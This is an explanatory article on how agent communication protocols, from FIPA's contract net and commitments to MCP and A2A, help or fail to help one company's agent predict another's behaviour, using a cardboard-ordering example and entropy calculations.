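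However, the two sides' records may disagree. Suppose the haulier delivers the pallet on Friday and reports this only to the buyer. The buyer's agent concludes that the seller has violated its commitment, but the seller's agent can't conclude this because it didn't receive the report. Or suppose the buyer pays into escrow, an account that a third party holds until the goods arrive. The buyer now expects a pallet, but the seller may not know about the payment. Given a set of commitments and messages, King and colleagues' method automatically adds the missing notifications, so that an agent can find out that it owes something.

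Messages can also be wrong about physical events. If the haulier reports that it delivered a pallet and the buyer denies it, the message record shows only that they disagree. They need evidence that both accept, such as a signed delivery note.

A commitment gives the buyer a yes-or-no outcome with a deadline, though it is not a prediction that the seller will deliver. The buyer can use these outcomes to score its forecasts and rate the seller. *Governing Governance* (2017) notes that each fulfilled or violated commitment also helps the parties decide whether to make more.

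*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies commitments to language-model agents. An agent that delegates a task opens a commitment, and the other agent becomes responsible only after it agrees. The first agent must then monitor the work, check the result and, if necessary, find a replacement. Simple rules block inconsistent moves, such as starting work before there is an agreement.

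In some of the tests, Nguyen and colleagues divided the tools randomly among the agents, so the agents had to delegate. Across mathematics, programming and tasks with tools, their system scored up to 18.7 points higher than strong alternatives. It also scored 10.2 points higher on a combined measure of how well agents reported failures, responded to them, overcame them and finished their tasks. But the agents were a team with one mission, and they all ran software that enforced the rules. A rival's agent might make the same commitment and have good reason to break it.

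### How much does a protocol tell the buyer?

An interaction protocol's contribution to prediction can be measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a question with two equally likely answers. For a set of possible messages with probabilities p, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

which equals log₂ n if there are n equally likely messages.

An agent can directly send 20 of the 22 acts in FIPA's library, and log₂ 20 is about 4.3 bits. The other two, "inform-if" and "inform-ref", are abbreviations for a choice between several "inform" messages.

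Now suppose the manufacturer invites offers under the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith and Randall Davis originally developed. In the version that FIPA (2002) published as the *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification*, it works as follows:

1. The buyer sends several sellers a call for proposals, which describes the task and sets a deadline.
2. Each seller replies with "propose" or "refuse".
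3. After the deadline, the buyer accepts one or more proposals, or none, and rejects the rest.
4. A seller whose proposal the buyer accepts is committed to the task. It later reports either that it has finished or that it has failed.

After the call for proposals, the buyer mainly has to predict whether a seller will propose or refuse. If these are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the protocol has removed about 3.3 bits. The seller may also reply "not-understood" at any point. If it does so 2 per cent of the time and otherwise proposes or refuses equally often, the uncertainty is about 1.1 bits. The seller may also not reply, but the buyer at least knows from the deadline when to stop waiting.

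The saving of 3.3 bits exaggerates the benefit, because it is correct only if a buyer without a protocol would consider all 20 acts equally likely. Even without a protocol, somebody who asks for an offer usually gets an offer or a refusal. If the buyer already gave each of these a probability of 0.45, and divided the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 18 acts, its uncertainty was only about 1.8 bits, of which the protocol removes about 0.8.

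The protocol also doesn't reduce the buyer's uncertainty about the price. If a seller that makes a proposal is equally likely to ask for any of the eight prices from 85 to 120 euros in steps of 5, that uncertainty stays at 3 bits. If the seller keeps nine promises in ten, the buyer also still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the pallet will arrive on time.

The usual Monday bargaining already follows a strict protocol, and the buyer's difficulty has almost entirely been predicting which of the two permitted moves the seller will choose.

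### When ontologies differ

FIPA's model of communication assumes that both agents already share an ontology for the subject of their conversation, but agents from different makers often will not. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) says that the ontology field in a FIPA message "named the problem without solving it". The field only names the definitions that the sender is using.

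FIPA's *Ontology Service Specification* (2000) proposed "ontology agents" that would store ontologies, translate between them and help other agents find one they share. In one example, a merchant's agent uses an ontology for wholesale products, but a customer's agent can use only a simpler one for selling products in general. The customer's agent learns from an ontology agent that the wholesale ontology extends the simpler one, so it asks the merchant's agent to use the simpler one. The two agents can then do business, though presumably without any terms that exist only in the wholesale ontology, such as a special discount for ten pallets.

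Translating between two ontologies works when somebody has already recorded how they are related. FIPA warned that translating between ontologies, or finding a shared one, is in general very difficult and not always possible. For example, a translator could convert a wholesaler's prices correctly only if it knew that they excluded tax.

Another solution is to have all agents refer to the same data. *G2CP* (2026) proposes this for agents that work on a common graph, a network of linked items in which each item has a unique identifier. Two agents that mention the same identifier mean the same item, so they have nothing to translate. A manufacturer and a wholesaler could similarly use a public catalogue of standard pallets, but they would first have to agree on the catalogue and then keep it up to date.

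### Norms and electronic institutions

If the wholesaler violates a commitment, the buyer needs someone to enforce it. A norm is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do, usually with a penalty for breaking it. An electronic institution is a software environment that admits agents in particular roles, such as buyer or seller, and applies norms to them. Researchers in Barcelona developed the idea in the 1990s, modelling it on the fish auction in the Spanish port of Blanes. In later versions, each agent's messages pass through a component of the institution that blocks any message the rules don't allow at that point.

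Blocking makes some behaviour completely predictable. If bids above an agent's deposit never get through, nobody has to forecast whether an agent will make one. But an institution can only block what passes through its software. It can't stop a lorry from being late, so for physical delivery it has to rely on sanctions. It might fine the wholesaler, keep its deposit, exclude its agent or publish the violation so that the wholesaler's reputation suffers.

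Sanctions help prediction by changing what is in the wholesaler's interest. Suppose the wholesaler has promised a pallet to the manufacturer, and another customer offers 30 euros more for it. Without a penalty, an agent that cares only about money sells to the other customer. If the institution imposes a fine of 40 euros and catches nine violations in ten, breaking the promise costs 36 euros on average, so the agent keeps it. If the institution catches only seven in ten, the average cost is 28 euros and the agent breaks the promise.

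The buyer can make this forecast without any record of the seller's past behaviour, but it needs a rough idea of how large the temptation is. It must also assume that the seller's agent understands the penalty and that the fine will reach the agent's owner. A bug, or an owner who plans to disappear next week, would make the forecast wrong. Both companies also have to trust whoever runs the institution, and an institution in one marketplace has no power over deals made elsewhere.

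### Sending the rules to newcomers

A newcomer may not know the local protocol. Its maker could program it with every protocol it might need, but then it could not take part in any that somebody invents later. De Silva and colleagues, whose bidding agent asks an auctioneer's agent for the rules, work out how the newcomer can receive a protocol and decide whether to use it:

1. The newcomer asks for the protocol in a simple request-and-reply exchange that every agent already knows.
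2. It receives the protocol as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. The diagram covers only the newcomer's part: which messages it should send or expect, which of its own functions it should run, and which conditions it should test.
3. It checks the diagram for errors, for loops that would cause problems, and for steps that would reveal private information. A sensitive step can have conditions. For example, the agent may pay only if it already wants the item and the protocol provides for delivery later.
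4. It marks the steps that fail these checks as unsafe, along with any steps that would lead to them. If it can't reach the end of the protocol without an unsafe step, it rejects the whole protocol.

Some risks appear only when the agent uses the protocol. The diagram may show that delivery follows payment, but the other agent may take the money and send nothing. De Silva and colleagues partly solve this by having the newcomer ask for a guarantee just before it pays. The guarantee is also a promise from an unknown agent, so it is useful mainly if somebody records it as a commitment and enforces it.

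The work was mostly theoretical and left a complete working system for later. It also assumed that all agents already share a communication standard, a language for message content, and ontologies that let them understand what they receive. A newcomer can therefore learn new rules for a conversation this way only if it already shares all three with the other agents.

### Rules and freedom

Strict rules make agents more predictable but can prevent them from using good opportunities. Chopra and colleagues try to limit this drawback with information protocols. A traditional protocol fixes the order of messages, whereas an information protocol specifies only what an agent must know before it can send each one and leaves other decisions to the agent.

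In one example, a buyer requests an item, the seller ships it and the buyer pays. The buyer may pay at any time after sending the request, before or after the goods arrive. The seller may ship as soon as it knows the order number and the item, which it can learn from either the request or the payment.

Three messages involve six events, a send and a receipt for each. If the only rule were that a message must be sent before it is received, these events could occur in 90 orders. The information protocol allows 12 of them, and a strict sequence of request, shipment and payment allows one. If all permitted orders are equally likely, the uncertainty falls from about 6.5 bits to 3.6 with the information protocol and to zero with the strict sequence. The 3.6 bits remain because the information protocol lets both companies decide, for example, whether they trust each other enough to pay or ship first.

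Software can check such a protocol before anyone builds an agent for it. Chopra and colleagues' tool tests whether every conversation can finish, and whether two agents could supply conflicting values for the same piece of information. In a faulty version of the example, the shipment and payment messages both set the value of "paid", and the tool finds a sequence in which the two agents do this independently. Because these checks apply only to the protocol, the buyer can learn from them that the conversation can finish properly, but not that the seller will carry it through.

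FIPA's own protocols had no formal model that would allow such checks, and they covered only a few patterns of interaction. Under the standard, a "not-understood" reply may end the conversation, and ending it may cancel any commitments made so far. A seller might therefore use this reply to get out of a deal.

### Why FIPA did not catch on

FIPA's standards became well known among researchers, and JADE, a popular Java toolkit for building agents, supported them. But the standards never came into wide commercial use, and Chopra and colleagues now call the approach long outdated. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* that the debate over meaning had crowded out practical issues that developers needed to resolve. Another likely reason is that few companies at the time had autonomous agents that needed to deal with unfamiliar agents, so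 most had little to gain from a complicated standard.

Language models have since allowed agents to do without such standards. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), developers don't have to design and share protocols and ontologies for agents that communicate in ordinary language. The cardboard buyer could ask, "Does 100 euros include tax?" An older program could ask this only if its designer had foreseen the problem.

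However, a language-model agent will ask what a term means only if it notices that the meaning is unclear. If both agents are confident about what "price" means, neither will ask. Free text also makes promises harder to identify. "We should be able to manage Thursday" might be a commitment or a polite estimate, and the two companies may disagree about which it was once the pallet is late. The agents could avoid this by bargaining in ordinary language and then recording the agreement in a fixed form that states the debtor, creditor, condition, result and deadline.

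## Do current agent protocols provide shared meaning?

Standard protocols now let developers connect agents from different makers without writing special software for each pair. These protocols specify how agents send messages and where each piece of information goes in a message. They mostly leave the agents to work out what the words mean, including whether a statement that something will be done by Thursday is a promise.

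### Connecting agents to tools and to each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A program called an MCP server lists the functions it offers and describes the inputs and outputs of each. An agent reads the list and calls the functions it needs. For example, the wholesaler's agent might use MCP to query the warehouse database for the number of pallets in stock. If it sends a word where a number is required, it gets an error in a standard form and can correct the call.

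*Beyond Message Passing* points out that MCP standardises only the form of a call. If the warehouse database returns "40", that figure may or may not include pallets other customers have reserved. An agent that wrongly assumes all 40 are available may promise cardboard the warehouse can't deliver, which will look to the buyer like an ordinary broken promise.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. An agent can use both. The buyer's agent would contact the wholesaler's agent through A2A, and the wholesaler's agent would check its stock through MCP, where the buyer could not see it.

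### An order under A2A

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which the project froze in March 2026, starts with the Agent Card, a file the wholesaler publishes, usually at a fixed place on its website. It gives the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where other agents can reach it, how they must identify themselves, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description and some tags, and may have sample requests. The wholesaler could describe a skill as "quotes prices for cardboard and arranges delivery" and give the sample request "ten pallets by Thursday". The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and has no field to define what a quoted price includes.

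An order could then go as follows:

1. The buyer's agent reads the card, picks the first listed connection method that it can use, and sends a message asking for a quotation for ten pallets by Thursday.
2. The seller's agent creates a task with its own identifier, and reports the task's state as "submitted" and then "working".
3. The seller's agent finds that it needs to know the thickness of the cardboard. It changes the state to "input required" and attaches a question. The buyer's agent answers in a message with the same task identifier.
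4. The seller's agent returns the quotation as an artifact, which is A2A's term for the output of a task, and changes the state to "completed".
5. The buyer's agent accepts the quotation. A completed task takes no further messages, so it starts a new task in the same conversation and refers back to the first.

"Completed" in step 4 means the agent has finished the quotation. A2A has no states for an offer, an acceptance, a payment or a delivery. If the second task is to arrange delivery, the specification doesn't settle whether the seller's agent should call it completed once it has booked a lorry or only once the pallets have arrived.

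A task can be in one of nine states. One of them just marks an unknown state, and these are the others:

| State | What the seller's agent reports | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | It has received the task | Whether it will do the task |
| Working | It is processing the task | When it will finish |
| Input required | It needs an answer from the buyer | Whether one answer will be enough |
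| Authentication required | It needs proof of identity or permission | What it will do with the access |
| Completed | It has finished successfully | Whether the result is right |
| Failed | The task ended in an error | Whether a second attempt would work |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before it was complete | How much the agent had already done |
| Rejected | It has decided not to do the task | Whether it couldn't or wouldn't |

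The seller's agent can attach an explanation to any of these, but it will usually be free text.

According to the specification, messages are also not a reliable way to deliver critical information, and the agent that runs the task can decide which ones to keep in the task's history. If the seller's agent promises delivery by Thursday in a progress message, that promise may be missing when the buyer retrieves the task on Friday to complain. The buyer's agent should therefore keep its own copy of every message or ask for the quotation to include the delivery date.

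### What a valid exchange lets the buyer predict

A2A is designed to work without access to agents' internals. Under its specification, agents cooperate using declared capabilities and the information they exchange, without sharing their thoughts, plans or tools. Ghumare notes that agents also don't learn each other's model or memory. Companies that don't want to reveal how their agents work can therefore still connect them.

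If both agents follow the specification, the buyer can predict much of the conversation's form. The seller's agent will answer a request with either a task or a single message. Updates will arrive in the order the agent produced them, and a finished task will stay finished. If the buyer asks for an optional feature that the card doesn't list, such as automatic notifications, it will get a specific error. By default, the buyer won't get a response to its request until the task ends or the seller's agent needs something.

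As with FIPA's protocols, the buyer can't predict the price or whether the lorry will come. It can't count on an answer to its request, because the seller's agent may reject a task immediately or after working on it for some time. The specification also doesn't guarantee that the buyer's attempt to cancel will work.

The Agent Card does little to narrow this down. It has no standard field for the underlying model or the owner's instructions. It requires a version number, but the wholesaler chooses it, and the field's definition doesn't specify which changes need a new one. The card may carry a digital signature, but a genuine card can still be inaccurate.

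When the Agentic AI Foundation announced its launch, Nick Cooper of OpenAI said that its open practices would help make agent development "more predictable, interoperable, and safe". This is plausible for development, because a programmer who follows a standard knows what other companies' software will accept. But knowing this isn't enough to predict what the agent at the other end will do once connected.

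### Can ordinary language replace an ontology?

An A2A message can contain text, files, links or structured data. Unlike FIPA's language, the protocol doesn't label a message as an offer, a question or a promise. It also doesn't come with an ontology. Agents have to rely on ordinary language for most purposes.

There is a good case for leaving the interpretation of messages to language models. *Beyond Message Passing* describes older systems that used hand-written ontologies as often too rigid for open-ended environments. A language model has already learned roughly what "pallet", "invoice" and "by Thursday" mean, and an agent that uses one can request missing details. In one of the A2A specification's examples, a client sends only "Book me a flight", and the agent replies by asking where the client wants to fly from and to.

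Ecma International has adopted a standard based on this idea, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (December 2025). Each part of a message carries a label for its format, such as text, and subformat, such as English, but the agents' own models have to interpret the English.

The argument against relying on ordinary language is that fluent replies can hide misunderstandings. Many ambiguous requests look complete. *Beyond Message Passing* gives the example "Book a flight to Springfield". A travel agent who doesn't ask which Springfield the customer means might book a flight to the wrong state. When software receives a badly formatted message, it returns an error and somebody fixes it, but an agent that misunderstands a well-formed message may answer confidently, and both sides then continue without noticing the mistake.

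Structured data doesn't necessarily help. In another of the specification's examples, a client asks for a list of its open IT support tickets and specifies that each entry must have a ticket number and a description, both as text. The two agents could follow this format exactly and still disagree about whether a ticket is open if the technician has fixed the problem but the customer hasn't confirmed the fix.

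Rare misunderstandings also add up over a whole order. Suppose an order depends on ten terms, such as the thickness of the cardboard, the tax and the latest delivery time. If the agents have a 98 per cent chance of reading each term the same way, independently of the other terms, they agree on all ten about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). If they notice and resolve half of their differences, this rises to about 90 per cent, so about one order in ten still contains a misunderstanding.

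Two agents that run on the same model would probably do better than this, because they are likely to fill in missing details the same way. But both might assume that a price includes tax while the wholesaler's invoicing software adds it, so agreement between the agents doesn't guarantee agreement between their owners.

Experiments confirm that language-model agents often fail to coordinate even though they can read each other's messages. In 2025 Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues examined records of several popular multi-agent systems and identified 14 ways they fail. These include withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. In one case, an agent had read that the username for a phone service had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the agent instructing it. That agent didn't ask, and the login attempts kept failing.

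CooperBench, a test published in January 2026, has two coding agents add different features to the same program while exchanging messages. Their success rate was on average about 30 per cent lower than when one agent did both jobs. Their messages were often vague, badly timed or wrong. The agents also departed from their stated plans and had mistaken expectations about each other's plans.

Neither study separates differences in meaning from other problems, such as poor planning. The agents also faced easier conditions than the cardboard buyer, because a single developer had designed each team that Cemri and colleagues examined, and both agents in CooperBench shared the goal of a working program. Agents from different makers with conflicting interests have more opportunities to misunderstand each other, but these studies can't show how much more often they would.

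### Ways to add shared meaning

*Beyond Message Passing* compares 18 protocols on nine features, based mainly on their official specifications. It credits 13 with explicit support for transporting messages, but only a few, including A2A, with explicit support for clarifying ambiguous requests. It gives MCP no credit for clarifying requests, keeping a shared context or verifying meaning. These ratings are the survey's own judgements, and it did not test any agents.

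The survey's table lists A2A as supporting clarification, but its text says that A2A doesn't specify how agents should negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. Both statements are defensible, because A2A's "input required" state gives an agent a standard way to pause and ask a question, but the protocol can't make the agent realise that it needs to ask.

When a protocol lacks such mechanisms, developers put them into prompts and extra software for each case, which *Beyond Message Passing* describes as a hidden burden. If each of 20 manufacturers agreed privately with each of 10 wholesalers on what "price" means, they would need 200 agreements. With A2A, they would no longer need 200 pieces of connecting software, but they would still need the 200 agreements.

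The survey proposes adding a layer in which each request includes its goal, the conditions that must hold before and after it, and the units of every number. Versioned rules would translate between the two sides' terms, but someone would still have to write those rules. If a translation was ambiguous, the software would ask for clarification or refer the matter to a person.

A2A already has a place for such definitions. Anyone can publish an extension, which is an optional addition to the protocol that can define extra fields for messages and results. A trade association could publish one for cardboard orders, with separate fields for the price before tax, the tax, the latest delivery time and the compensation for lateness. If the wholesaler marked this extension as required, its agent would have to return an error to any buyer's agent that didn't declare support for it. The two agents could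 then record their final agreement in these fields. Software can easily check that the tax field contains a number, but not that the seller understood what the number was for.

Companies are adding meaning in this way for particular purposes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A to shopping with the Agent Payments Protocol. Customers' and merchants' agents discuss products, prices and orders through A2A, and the new protocol handles payment authorisation. This could help establish whether the buyer's agent was allowed to spend the money, but not whether the seller will deliver.

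Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead lets agents create the definitions themselves. They use natural language for unusual requests. For frequent exchanges, they agree on a written description of the format and reuse it. The cardboard buyer and seller could do this after a few Mondays, but they might still interpret a term in the description differently.

In *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose that future 6G mobile networks send only the features of a message that matter for the task. The receiver would reconstruct the rest from a shared store of knowledge. A camera at the loading bay might send "one pallet, corner crushed" instead of a photograph. Their design has one layer for working out agents' intentions, one for encoding meaning, and one for coordination. For the first layer they review methods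 for modelling opponents, so in their design prediction helps agents communicate and communication helps them predict each other.

Zhang and colleagues expect the main benefits to be less data to transmit and better resistance to noise. They list the management and security of the shared knowledge, and the lack of standards, among the unsolved problems. If the buyer's copy of this knowledge differed from the seller's, the buyer might reconstruct something the seller never meant.

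### Who sets the standards, and who uses them

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which started in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A2A joined on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, and that its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A neutral host is useful because these companies compete, and few would want to depend on a protocol that a rival could change at will.

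It is less clear how widely agents from unrelated companies use A2A with one another. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) gave the same figure in August. This figure doesn't measure how many of these organisations' agents regularly give tasks to another company's agents. One of the Agentic AI Foundation's most concrete examples is Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which uses A2A to pass tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. But Huawei chose the protocol for its own platform, so this is a more orderly setting than an open system where unfamiliar agents meet.

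Companies that use A2A may also use different versions. Version 1.0 renamed the task states and operations and replaced several fields in the Agent Card, so software for version 0.3 can't read version 1.0 without a compatibility mode. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, the official JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, the documentation for its agent service, describes a version 0.3 card. If the buyer's agent supports only version 0.3 and the seller's agent only version 1.0, the buyer gets an error. This is inconvenient, but both companies can see the problem, unlike a disagreement about tax.

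The buyer first has to find sellers. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a standard that appeared in the summer of 2026, is meant to help agents find tools, services and other agents. Branscombe's *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026) reports that people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote the standard. She points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. ARD could give the cardboard buyer a longer list of wholesalers, but the buyer would then have to predict the behaviour of more unfamiliar sellers.

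Public bodies have concentrated on security and compatibility. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Zhang and colleagues note that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has made "AI and Communication" one of six main uses for 6G. Neither effort aims to define what agents' messages mean in a particular trade.

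OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion are working on a different kind of compatibility. Their group, Interoperable Context (2026), commits in an open letter to common formats that let customers move their documents, instructions and skills from one AI product to another. A manufacturer could then replace its buying agent without explaining its business again. Under the letter, conversation histories, memories and other internal states may stay private, and it doesn't address how to predict another company's agent. If such formats make switching products easier, the agent behind a wholesaler's name may even change more often.

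### Are there too many protocols?

Many developers complain that there are too many agent protocols. Besides MCP, A2A and ARD, Branscombe lists the Agent Network Protocol, a project called AGNTCY for finding and identifying agents, and a proposal for moving agents' messages off HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. The names are confusing too, as she mentions three protocols abbreviated to ACP: one from IBM for communication between agents, one that connects coding agents to programmers' editing software, and one from OpenAI and Stripe for shopping. *Beyond Message Passing* compares two more protocols. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were engaged in a "land grab".

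The usual reply is that the protocols serve different layers. The Agentic AI Foundation assigns each of its projects a separate job. AGENTS.md gives agents instructions for a software project, goose runs an agent, MCP connects it to tools, agentgateway controls the traffic, and A2A connects it to other agents. This is a fair answer for MCP and A2A, because a company can use both. It is weaker for protocols that do the same job, such as A2A and the Agent Network Protocol, though mergers have removed some of the overlap. IBM's protocol for communication between agents, for example, became part of A2A in August 2025. None of the foundation's five layers covers what a price includes or when a delivery counts as late, so the cardboard buyer and seller would still have to agree on these themselves.
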